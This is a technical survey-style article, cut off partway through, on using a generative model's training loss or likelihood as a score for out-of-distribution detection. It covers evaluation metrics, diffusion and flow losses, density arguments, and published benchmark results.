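# Training loss as a score for out-of-distribution detection

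## Out-of-distribution detection and the per-sample loss

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. An input from that distribution is in-distribution (ID), even if it was not in the training data, and an input from any other distribution is OOD. The task exists because a trained model returns an output for any input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, noted that classifiers often fail silently when the test data differ from the training data, giving wrong predictions with high confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the task's name.

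The per-sample loss is the value of a model's training objective on one input, averaged over any random noise that the objective uses. It is an obvious candidate for detecting out-of-distribution inputs because training lowers it on the training data, so a low loss on a new input seems to show that the model has learned from similar inputs. A number interpreted this way is called a familiarity score. Researchers disagree about whether the loss should be interpreted this way. Some defend the practice, while others hold that the loss mainly reflects how hard an input is to predict, whether or not it is familiar. Others trust the loss only alongside a second loss, or prefer to compute a different quantity from the same model.

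### The task

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, state the problem in its usual form. A scoring function $S$ assigns a number to each input $x$, and a detector with threshold $\tau$ labels the input OOD if $S(x) > \tau$ and ID otherwise. With the loss as the score, a higher loss counts as evidence that the input is OOD. Practitioners usually have only ID data for choosing $\tau$, since the purpose is to catch inputs that nobody foresaw. A common choice is the value below which 95% of ID scores fall.

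*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents out-of-distribution detection as a statistical hypothesis test with a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that $x$ comes from the training distribution $P$. The alternative is that $x$ comes from some $Q$ in a family of other distributions, but in practice nobody can specify that family.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal account in earlier work of how different $Q$ must be from $P$, and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They define $Q$ as OOD relative to $P$ if, for any fraction below 1, some region contains more than that fraction of $Q$'s probability and almost none of $P$'s. By this definition, a photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals, but a collection of the same animals in different proportions is not. No test on a single picture could detect a change in proportions anyway. It follows from the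 definition that if $P$ and $Q$ hardly overlap, a perfect detector exists in principle, and any overlap between the scores of ID and OOD inputs is a defect of the score.

OOD detection also differs from anomaly detection, though the two share many methods. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an anomaly may be a rare but genuine member of the training distribution, in which case the distribution has not shifted. This matters for a loss-based score because a rare ID input may well have a high loss.

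### Changes of content and changes of style

The literature distinguishes two types of shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but the input looks different, as with a blurred photograph, a cartoon, or a scan from another hospital's machine. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats these as separate axes, and two datasets can differ along both. For a model trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects, photographs of places are shifted in both ways.

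*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found no consensus on whether a detector should flag images like the blurred photograph of a dog. Earlier studies either left them out of their tests or counted them as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) instead counts them as ID, because a classifier ought to be able to label them. That convention suits someone who wants to protect a classifier, but it fits a generative model less well. When a model learns to reproduce photographs without labels, its objective doesn't include the class "dog" or otherwise separate content from style, so its loss may respond to either. Blur also counts as a difference if the question is whether an input resembles the training distribution.

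Researchers also distinguish near OOD from far OOD. The standard examples start from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred other classes, such as apples and bottles. Both are subsets of a larger collection, Tiny Images, so they differ in content but very little in low-level image statistics, and CIFAR-100 is near OOD for a CIFAR-10 model. SVHN, which consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs, differs in both and is far OOD. One would expect any sensible score to detect far OOD images more easily than near ones.

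Differences in content between datasets are less clear-cut than the dataset names suggest. Wang and colleagues consider CIFAR poorly suited to defining a semantic shift because it has no explicit taxonomy for determining which classes are distinct.

### Losses that need no label

A loss can serve as a score only if one can compute it from the input alone. Five losses in common use qualify.

The simplest in form is the negative log-likelihood. A generative model with parameters $\theta$ assigns each input a probability, or for continuous data a probability density, and the loss is

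$$-\log p_\theta(x).$$

For images this is usually a density, so the loss can be negative, and only comparisons between inputs carry meaning.

Many models cannot compute $p_\theta(x)$ exactly. A variational autoencoder pairs an encoder $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, which maps the input to a distribution over short codes $z$, with a decoder $p_\theta(x \mid z)$, which maps codes back to inputs. Its training loss is the negative of the variational bound, which can never be smaller than the negative log-likelihood:

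$$-\log p_\theta(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is the error in rebuilding the input from its code. The other term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution differs from $p(z)$, the distribution that the model assumes for codes in general. The gap between the two sides of the inequality varies from input to input with the quality of the encoder, so a high loss can mean that the model assigns the input a low probability, or only that the encoder handles it badly.

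An ordinary autoencoder drops the probabilities. An encoder $f$ compresses the input, a decoder $g$ rebuilds it, and the loss is the reconstruction error

$$\|x - g(f(x))\|^2.$$

This number is not derived from a probability density, but it matches the reconstruction term of the variational loss, up to scale and a constant, when the decoder is Gaussian with fixed variance.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an input with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at a random level $t$, and the network $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ has to predict the noise from the mixture. The denoising loss is

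$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\; t)\big\|^2,$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of signal and noise. Each draw of $t$ and $\epsilon$ gives a different error, so a usable score needs an average over several. With suitable weights on the noise levels, this loss is also the main term of a variational bound. The same network can even yield a log-likelihood. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, follow a deterministic path from the input to pure noise, evaluate the known Gaussian density at the far end, and correct for how much the path stretched or squeezed space on the way. One trained diffusion model thus offers several different "losses" for the same input, and they need not rank inputs alike.

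For text, a language model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. The next-token loss of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Without the $1/n$, the sum is the negative log-likelihood of the whole text. Dividing by the length keeps long texts from looking unfamiliar just because they are long.

This list omits cross-entropy, the most familiar training loss. A classifier minimises $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label, so the loss cannot be computed for an unlabelled input. Under a semantic shift, even an annotator could not supply a correct label from the model's classes. If those classes are only cars and trucks, for example, none of them fits a picture of a dog. One could substitute the model's predicted class for $y$, but the result is the negative log of the model's confidence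 in its own prediction, a score with a different rationale from that of the loss.

### How to measure separation

Given the losses of many ID and OOD inputs, several metrics summarise how well a loss threshold could separate the two groups.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a random OOD input has a higher loss than a random ID input. Chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards. An inversion occurs when OOD inputs have lower loss than ID inputs on average. Flipping the sign of the score in advance cannot fix an inversion, because the right sign depends on OOD data that are not yet available.

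FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition, which treats ID as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two figures can differ when the ID and OOD score histograms have different shapes, and published tables do not always make clear which definition they use. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

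The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how common each class is. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. A random detector's AUPR is about the base rate of the positive class, so an AUPR means little without that rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a grammar tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on tweets, using the tagger's confidence as the score. The AUROC was 80%. The AUPR was 98% with newspaper words as the positive class and 41% with tweets. Both calculations used the same scores, but newspaper words made up 92% of the test and tweets under 8%.

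Histogram overlap is the area that the two normalised histograms share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical curves. It is closely related to detection error, which *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) defines as the lowest error rate that any threshold can reach when both classes are equally common. If the curves cross only once and the OOD losses lie higher, this error is half the overlap. However, overlap does not show whether the OOD losses are higher or lower than the ID losses. When the histograms do not overlap, the AUROC is 1 if all the OOD losses lie above the ID losses, 0 if they all lie below, and 0.5 if half lie above every ID loss and half lie below.

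### A worked example

Let ID losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and let OOD losses follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random OOD loss and a random ID loss then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is 1.645 standard deviations above the ID mean, so FPR95 is $\Phi(1.645 - d)$. The overlap between the two distributions is $2\,\Phi(-d/2)$.

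| Distance between the means | AUROC | FPR95 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 74% | 62% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.92 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.98 | 9% | 13% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale for AUROC, which they call debatable, on which 0.76 counts as "fair" and anything above 0.90 as "excellent". But at an AUROC of 0.76, the usual threshold lets through about three in four OOD inputs, and at an "excellent" 0.92 it still lets through more than one in three. AUROC can be high despite these misses because it covers every possible threshold, including those that would reject half of all legitimate inputs. In practice, a detector can only use thresholds that reject few legitimate inputs.

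The problem is worse when OOD inputs are rare. The best row of the table has an AUROC of 0.98, but if only 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, its threshold catches 91 of them and also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs. That makes 495 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in six is correct.

Real histograms are not normal curves of equal width, and the gap between the measures can be wider than in the table. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features that an image classifier computes from CIFAR-10, and used the model's log-likelihood to detect CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 86.45% and the FPR95 was 63.11%, whereas such curves with the same AUROC would have given an FPR95 of about 54%. A related score from the same model, the density at the noise end of the path, had an AUROC of 88.54% and an FPR95 of 44.14%. The AUROC was only two points higher but the FPR95 was nineteen points lower,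 so the AUROC alone does not show whether a loss-based score is usable. On the far-OOD SVHN images, the log-likelihood did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 93.28% and an FPR95 of 26.03%.

### Seen in training, or from the same distribution

OOD detection tests whether an input comes from the distribution the model was trained on. Membership tests, which matter chiefly for text, try to establish whether a particular item was in the training set. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a held-out CIFAR-10 photograph is ID even though it was not in the training set. A low loss might be evidence of membership or of being ID, so an experiment has to distinguish between them.

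The in-distribution (ID) losses in every comparison should come from held-out data, because a model with enough capacity reaches a lower loss on its training examples than on fresh examples from the same source. Suppose the training, held-out ID and OOD losses are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The mean OOD loss is one standard deviation above the mean training loss, and the mean held-out loss is halfway between them. The OOD inputs then give an AUROC of 0.76 when compared with training inputs but 0.64 when compared with held-out inputs, and the difference is due to memorisation. A threshold set to accept 95% of the training inputs would also reject nearly 13% of new ID inputs instead of the intended 5%.

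When Järve and colleagues trained their diffusion model on CIFAR-100 features for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the log-likelihoods of held-out CIFAR-100 images drifted away from those of the training images, which they suspect was due to overfitting. With the held-out images as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, the AUROC was 0.731.

Zhang and colleagues built this precaution into OpenOOD, a public benchmark for image classifiers that Yahiaoui and colleagues were still using in 2026. It has four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset called ImageNet-200. For each CIFAR dataset, the near-OOD sets are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365 (scenes). The ImageNet benchmarks use SSB-hard and NINCO as near OOD, and iNaturalist,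 Textures and OpenImage-O as far OOD. For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD uses 9,000 ID images for testing and another 1,000 for tuning, and it leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlaps with CIFAR. It uses separate OOD images for tuning because earlier authors had often tuned their detectors on the test images. The near/far split for CIFAR is based on image content. ImageNet's thousand classes leave little that is plainly "far", so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Lower scores on the near group are therefore partly a result of how the groups were chosen.

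## The case for reading low loss as familiarity

Using density to detect unfamiliar inputs predates deep generative models. In the early 1990s, Christopher Bishop proposed a way to help validate neural networks by fitting a density to the training inputs and flagging any new input where that density is low. The negative log-likelihood is high exactly where the density is low, so a generative model trained to minimise it already computes the score that Bishop's method needs.

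Järve and colleagues still defend reading low loss as familiarity, as do Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. Both groups accept that likelihood has a poor record on raw images. They attribute this to modeling pixels, and expect the score to work when a good density model learns from the features of a pre-trained network instead.

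### When density gives the best ranking

Let $p(x)$ be the density of ID inputs and $q(x)$ that of OOD inputs, and suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, q(x)}{\alpha\, q(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x)}.$$

Because $q$ is unknown, Bishop, in Järve and colleagues' restatement of his argument, assumes that it is a constant $c$ over some region of the input space and zero elsewhere. Within that region, only $p(x)$ varies between inputs, and an input is more likely OOD than ID when $p(x) < \alpha c/(1-\alpha)$. The values of $\alpha$ and $c$ affect the threshold but not the ranking of the inputs.

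Järve and colleagues extend this from a single decision to the whole ranking. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, concerns the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Among all detectors with a given rate of false alarms, the one that thresholds $r(x)$ catches the most OOD inputs. That holds at every false-alarm rate, so no score has a higher AUROC than $r$. Since AUROC depends only on order, any increasing function of $r$ does equally well. If $q(x) = c$, then

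$$-\log p(x) = \log r(x) - \log c,$$

and the negative log-likelihood is itself an optimal score. Under the uniform assumption, then, no other score computed from the same input can beat the true density, however elaborate it is.

Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary. The general condition is that the ratio $r(x) = g(p(x))$ for some decreasing function $g$. All points with the same ID density must also have the same OOD density, and the ratio must fall as the ID density rises. For example, the condition holds if ID inputs are standard normal numbers and OOD inputs are normal with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. The ID density and the ratio then depend only on the distance from zero, and as that distance grows, the density falls and the ratio rises.

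Two small changes to the example break the condition. In the first, the OOD inputs have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The points $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ have the same ID density, but the first is far more likely to be OOD. The best possible AUROC is 0.921, but ranking by ID density reaches only 0.855. In the second, the OOD inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation ½. They are concentrated near the peak of the ID density, so $g$ is increasing, and the AUROC of the negative log-likelihood is 0.295. In both cases the detector has the exact ID density, so better training would not help.

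Järve and colleagues propose the uniform assumption for people who have no idea where OOD inputs will fall. Anyone who does have an idea can train the detector on example outliers instead. But not knowing $q$ does not make it uniform. A random draw from the uniform distribution over small colour images is almost always coloured static, and a detector that is optimal against static may do badly against images of house numbers. Whether $q$ is uniform also depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Järve and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, since OOD data might be close to uniform in some other space. They conjecture that a suitable transformation always exists, and leave the proof to future work.

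### From the denoising loss to density

When the training loss is the negative log-likelihood, the argument applies to it directly, up to errors in the model's density. A diffusion model needs another step. Let $\lambda(t) = \log(\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2)$ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the noise level $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The denoising loss then gives a bound on the negative log-likelihood:

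$$-\log p_\theta(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[-\lambda'(t)\,\big\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t\epsilon,\,t)\big\|^2\Big] + C(x).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the sum of two terms from the ends of the noise range. A suitable schedule keeps them small or nearly constant. The factor $-\lambda'(t)$ weights each noise level by how fast the signal-to-noise ratio changes there.

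Most implementations drop this weight. If $\lambda$ falls linearly with $t$, the weight is constant, so dropping it only rescales the loss. Järve and colleagues also write their loss without a weight, and their "linear" schedule seems to be linear in $\lambda$. But under the popular cosine schedule, with $\alpha_t = \cos(\pi t/2)$ and $\sigma_t = \sin(\pi t/2)$, the weight is $2\pi/\sin(\pi t)$, which is more than six times as large at $t = 0.05$ as at $t = 0.5$.

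The weights can change how inputs rank. Suppose a network's squared error on input A is 0.6 at the low noise level and 0.1 at the middle one, while its error on input B is 0.4 at both. The unweighted sum is 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so B looks less familiar. Weighting the same errors gives a total of about 3.9 for A and 3.0 for B, so A now looks less familiar.

Dropping the likelihood weight from the loss harms the score more than the network. An ideal network makes the best possible prediction at each noise level separately, so changing the weights would not change its predictions. Ding and colleagues trained their network without likelihood weights and still computed a likelihood from it by following the deterministic path from input to noise.

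In one simple case even the unweighted loss puts inputs in the right order. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CAD*, use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes noise and input in the proportions $1-u$ and $u$, and the network has to predict the difference $x - \epsilon$ from the mixture. If the training data are standard normal numbers and the network is perfect, its remaining error at mixing share $u$ is

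$$\frac{u\epsilon - (1-u)x}{u^2 + (1-u)^2}.$$

Squaring this and averaging over the noise and over $u$ gives an expected loss of $\tfrac{\pi}{4}(1 + x^2)$. The negative log-likelihood is $x^2/2$ plus a constant, so the two rank all inputs in the same order. The loss is still $\pi/4$ at $x = 0$, the most probable input, because even a perfect network cannot determine exactly how much of a mixture is noise.

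With real data this unavoidable part of the loss differs from input to input. Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Mismatching*, separate it from the part that reflects unfamiliarity. Let $\hat\epsilon_P$ be the ideal noise predictor for the training distribution $P$, and $\hat\epsilon_Q$ the ideal one for another distribution $Q$. For inputs from $Q$ at mixing share $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_P\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_Q\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_Q\|^2 + (1-u)^2 J(Q_u\,\|\,P_u).$$

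The left side is the trained model's average loss on inputs from $Q$. The first term on the right is the loss a perfect model of $Q$ would have on those inputs, which measures how difficult they are. In the second term, $P_u$ and $Q_u$ are the distributions of the noisy mixtures, and the Fisher divergence $J$ is the mean squared difference between the gradients of their log-densities. This term is never negative, and it is zero when $Q = P$.

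The familiarity reading works only if OOD inputs have a higher average loss than ID inputs. The equation shows that this happens when OOD inputs are at least as difficult as ID inputs, or when they are somewhat easier but the divergence term makes up the difference. If they are much easier, they have a lower average loss than ID inputs, as often happens with images. The equation holds only for averages, because on a single input an extra cross term can raise or lower the loss.

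This also affects the choice of noise level. With little noise, $1-u$ is close to zero, so the divergence term shrinks as long as $J$ stays bounded, and difficulty dominates the loss. With a great deal of noise, the mixtures from $P$ and $Q$ become almost identical. The ideal network then relies almost entirely on the average of its training data, and differences in loss between inputs reflect little more than their squared distances from that average. At intermediate levels, the loss can reflect structure finer than the mean without being dominated by difficulty.

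### Likelihood on the features of a classifier

Järve and colleagues tested whether density works better as a score when it is computed on a classifier's features instead of on pixels. For each of three OpenOOD benchmarks, they took the ResNet-18 image classifier that OpenOOD supplies, computed the 512 features in its last hidden layer for every training image, and trained a diffusion model on those features. They compared three scores. "Exact likelihood" is the full log-density of the features, and "prior likelihood" is only the Gaussian density at the noise end of the diffusion path. The third score, the top-K diffusion loss, uses the denoising loss at $t = 1$, the noisiest level.

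The table gives AUROC in per cent, and its lower rows show three of the comparison methods. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to nearby training features. MLS uses the classifier's largest raw output, and ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
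|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | 87.3 | 91.7 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 52.2 | 63.8 |
| Prior likelihood | 89.4 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Top-K diffusion loss | 87.7 | 90.4 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 85.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| MLS | 87.5 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 82.9 | 91.1 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 91.3 |

The CIFAR-10 results support reading low loss as familiarity. Both likelihoods rank far-OOD images correctly more than nine times in ten, and on near-OOD images they are within about three points of the nearest-neighbour score. These are good results for a score with a bad reputation. However, neither likelihood beats the nearest-neighbour score in any of the six comparisons, and on ImageNet-200 the exact likelihood is barely better than chance for near-OOD images.

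Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or trained too briefly for 200 classes. One of their checks supports this. A single Gaussian with independent coordinates, which takes under a minute to fit on an ordinary processor, reached 70.9 on the near-OOD images of ImageNet-200. The features evidently contain density information that the diffusion model did not learn.

They also conclude from these checks that better density estimators generally make better detectors. The diffusion model beats the simple estimators on both CIFAR benchmarks, but the pattern doesn't hold among the simple estimators. A mixture of Gaussians should fit the data at least as well as a single Gaussian, which is a special case of it, yet the mixture did worse on the near-OOD images of all three benchmarks (62.9 against 69.2 on CIFAR-10).

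### What the top-K loss measures

The top-K diffusion loss looks like the best news in the table for anyone who wants to use the loss itself, because it stays at 80.9 where the likelihood collapses. But it is not a plain loss. Järve and colleagues trained the diffusion model so that it can take a class label as an additional input. To score an image, they take the five classes that the ResNet-18 considers most likely, and for each class $k$ they compute a denoising loss $L_k$ with that label, averaged over 20 draws of noise. The score is then the largest value of a softmax over the negated losses:

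$$\max_k \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{-L_j}}.$$

A high score counts as evidence that the image is ID. It means one class fits the features clearly better than the other four. Adding 100 to all five losses would leave the score unchanged, so it does not depend on the overall level of the loss, which is what the familiarity reading is about.

Choosing $t = 1$ makes the score even less like a measure of density. At that level the features are almost entirely noise, so the class label is nearly all the information available to the network. Its best prediction is then close to the average feature vector of the class, and the five losses differ mainly because the input is at different distances from the five class averages. This makes the top-K loss something like a measure of classifier confidence. Its result on ImageNet-200 is good evidence that a diffusion model's losses contain useful information,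 but weak evidence that a low loss means the input is familiar.

Järve and colleagues used the noisiest level for two reasons. The prior likelihood, which depends on the noise end of the path, had often separated the datasets better than the exact likelihood. It also separated them earlier in training. After 59 epochs it already differed between ID and OOD features, while the exact likelihoods still overlapped, though both separated the datasets by the end. In an appendix, they compare the plain denoising loss with the top-K score at $t = 0.9$, $0.95$ and $1$, and conclude that the choice of level matters for both, even within this narrow range.

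*MATCH* (2026), which looks for defects in objects photographed from several angles, takes a similar shortcut. It trains a flow-matching model on defect-free images, traces each test image back to the noise end of the flow, and scores it only by the Gaussian density there.

### How much depends on the encoder

Ding and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale, with nine pre-trained image encoders. They used ImageNet-1K as ID data and OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O as OOD data. They first confirmed the problem on pixels, where a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images a lower negative log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The same kind of model on ResNet-18 features gave CIFAR-10 the lower value.

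The next table gives the average AUROC over the four OOD datasets for feature likelihood, computed without ID labels, and for nearest-neighbour distance on the same features.

| Encoder | Architecture | Trained with labels | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Yes | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | No | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| Swin | Transformer | Yes | 91.6 | 92.2 |
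| DINO | Transformer | No | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| ResNet50d | Convolutional | Yes | 83.2 | 89.7 |
| DeiT | Transformer | Yes | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| RepVGG | Convolutional | Yes | 82.0 | 87.8 |
| BiT | Convolutional | Yes | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | Transformer | No | 63.8 | 66.6 |

With ViT features, likelihood does better than nearest neighbours, with an FPR95 of 22.8% against 39.2%. When Ding and colleagues also gave the diffusion model the classifier's predicted labels, the average AUROC rose to 96.35, just ahead of the best competitor, ViM, at 96.23. They base their claim that likelihood can match the state of the art on these results.

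The other rows are less favourable to the likelihood. Nearest-neighbour distance beats it with seven of the nine encoders, although the number of neighbours was tuned and the likelihood has nothing comparable to tune. The likelihood trails by more than three points with all three convolutional encoders. Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional features, which have 2,048 or more dimensions compared with 768 or 1,024 for the transformers, may need a larger diffusion model.

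The choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of score. The AUROC of the likelihood is 31 points lower with the worst encoder than with the best. With MAE features and iNaturalist as the OOD set, it is 41.4, which is below chance, so using features instead of pixels does not guarantee that in-distribution images get higher likelihoods than OOD images. Nearest-neighbour distance is also below chance in this setting, at 48.0, which suggests that the encoder did not separate the two datasets.

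The same pattern appeared with medical images. Ding and colleagues treated microscope images of tissue without tumours as ID and images with tumours as OOD. Likelihood had an AUROC of 89.4 on features from Uni, an encoder for tissue images, and 61.3 on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

These results leave some doubt about whether low loss reflects familiarity with the ID data alone. The diffusion model was trained only on ID features, but most of the encoders had trained on ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than the thousand that count as ID here. The encoder may have learned to separate the other classes because its training included labelled examples of them. In that case, the encoder's wider training partly explains the detection.

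Still, one of Ding and colleagues' findings is what we would expect if low loss indicates familiarity. They trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features, choosing depth, learning rate and training time at random. The models that assigned higher likelihood to held-out ID features were also better at detecting OOD inputs, so in this feature space, at least, improving the density model improves the detector.

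### The plain denoising loss in use

These experiments mostly used an exact likelihood, but several detectors published in 2026 use the denoising error largely unmodified. They are trained mainly on normal products or records and used to detect defective or faulty ones. This may be an easier setting for the loss than comparisons between image datasets. A faulty chip resembles a sound one in most respects, so the two should be about equally difficult to denoise, and the divergence term in Chen and colleagues' equation then determines which has the higher loss.

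*Diffuse to Detect* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the loss to electrical tests of an automotive chip to find latent defects, which pass every functional test but cause failures later. An autoencoder compresses more than a thousand measurements per chip into 128 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to denoise these numbers for healthy chips. The score is the plain noise-prediction error, averaged over ten noise levels from step 100 to step 550 of a 1,000-step schedule, so it leaves out the lightest and heaviest noise.

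On the first dataset, with 7 defective chips among 6,255, the loss had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.716 for the local outlier factor, the best of 21 other methods. At a threshold that passes 95% of healthy chips, the loss detected three of the seven defects, and no other method detected more than one. But with so few defects, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1, roughly twice the lead over the local outlier factor. The threshold would also reject about 156 healthy chips.

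On the second dataset the AUROC was only 0.639, against 0.629 for the next best method. At the same threshold, the loss caught seven of 41 defects, or 17%, where a random score would catch about 5%. Yin and colleagues describe the seven as all of the defects in the test set, but their summary of the data lists 41, and only that number matches the anomaly rate they give.

How well the loss detected abnormal chips also depended on the model's design. Without information about each chip's position on the wafer, the AUROC on the first dataset fell by 0.234, to little better than chance. When the network processed the 128 numbers in coarser blocks, the AUROC fell to 0.343, which means abnormal chips tended to have lower loss than normal ones. The objective and the chips were the same in each case, so these changes came from how well the network had learned what normal chips look like.

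Li and colleagues use the flow-matching error to find table rows whose values don't fit their context, such as a pressure reading that is wrong for a machine's operating mode. They evaluate each row 256 times, sampling noise levels evenly from the whole range instead of choosing one. They also divide the error in each column by a measure of that column's spread and cap the result at 10, so that one extreme value cannot dominate. On 20 datasets, their method had the best average rank of 14 methods on all three metrics, though its lead in AUROC was small (an average rank of 2.05, against 2.10 for the runner-up).

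The researchers created the anomalies in that benchmark by picking rows at random and shifting every measured value up or down by a random amount. This scatters the anomalies in all directions around the normal data, which is close to the uniform alternative in Bishop's argument. A density-like score should therefore do well on this benchmark, but it may do worse on real faults.

Other detectors use a single noise level. *FirstDiff* (2026), a detector for time series, runs only the first denoising step and compares the predicted noise, or its error, with what the network produces for normal data. Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026), in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, argue that one well-chosen level is enough. If the noise is too low, the network never learns about the sparse regions where anomalies lie, and if it is too high, the network smooths away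 the differences between normal and anomalous rows.

One method gives each column of a table its own noise level. Columns with heavier tails, as measured by kurtosis, get more noise. The base level is 0.5, with limits of 0.1 and 2.0. To score a row, the method feeds it to the network without adding noise and measures the size of the noise the network predicts. This is the denoising error for a noise draw of exactly zero. On 57 datasets, with only normal rows in the training data, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.627. A single level for all columns gave 0.584, and a method that combines many levels gave 0.550 with the same type of network.

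The score did much worse when the training data included unlabelled anomalies. Its average area fell to 0.188, below the 0.239 of nearest-neighbour distance in the same test. Livernoche and colleagues explain that the network learns to give a small value to every training row, anomalies included. They raised the area to 0.343, recovering part of the drop, by discarding the most suspicious rows from each training batch. As a measure of familiarity, the low values for those anomalies were arguably correct because the network had trained on them, but they were useless to someone who wanted to find the anomalies.

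## The case that loss measures how hard an input is to predict

Likelihood's poor record on raw images comes largely from one study. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's method on deep generative models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, expecting it to work. They trained models on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of SVHN's house numbers. The house numbers had higher likelihood, and therefore lower loss, than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

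According to many of the explanations proposed since then, a low loss mainly means that an input is easy to predict, and familiarity is only one of the things that can make it easy. House numbers, for example, are simple images with a few flat colours and little texture, and a model can predict simple images well even if it has never trained on anything like them.

### House numbers under a model of photographs

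Nalisnick and colleagues worked mostly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps each input $x$ to a code $z$ of the same size. Training makes the codes of the training data look like Gaussian noise, and the exact log-density of an input is

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the Gaussian log-density of the code. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$.

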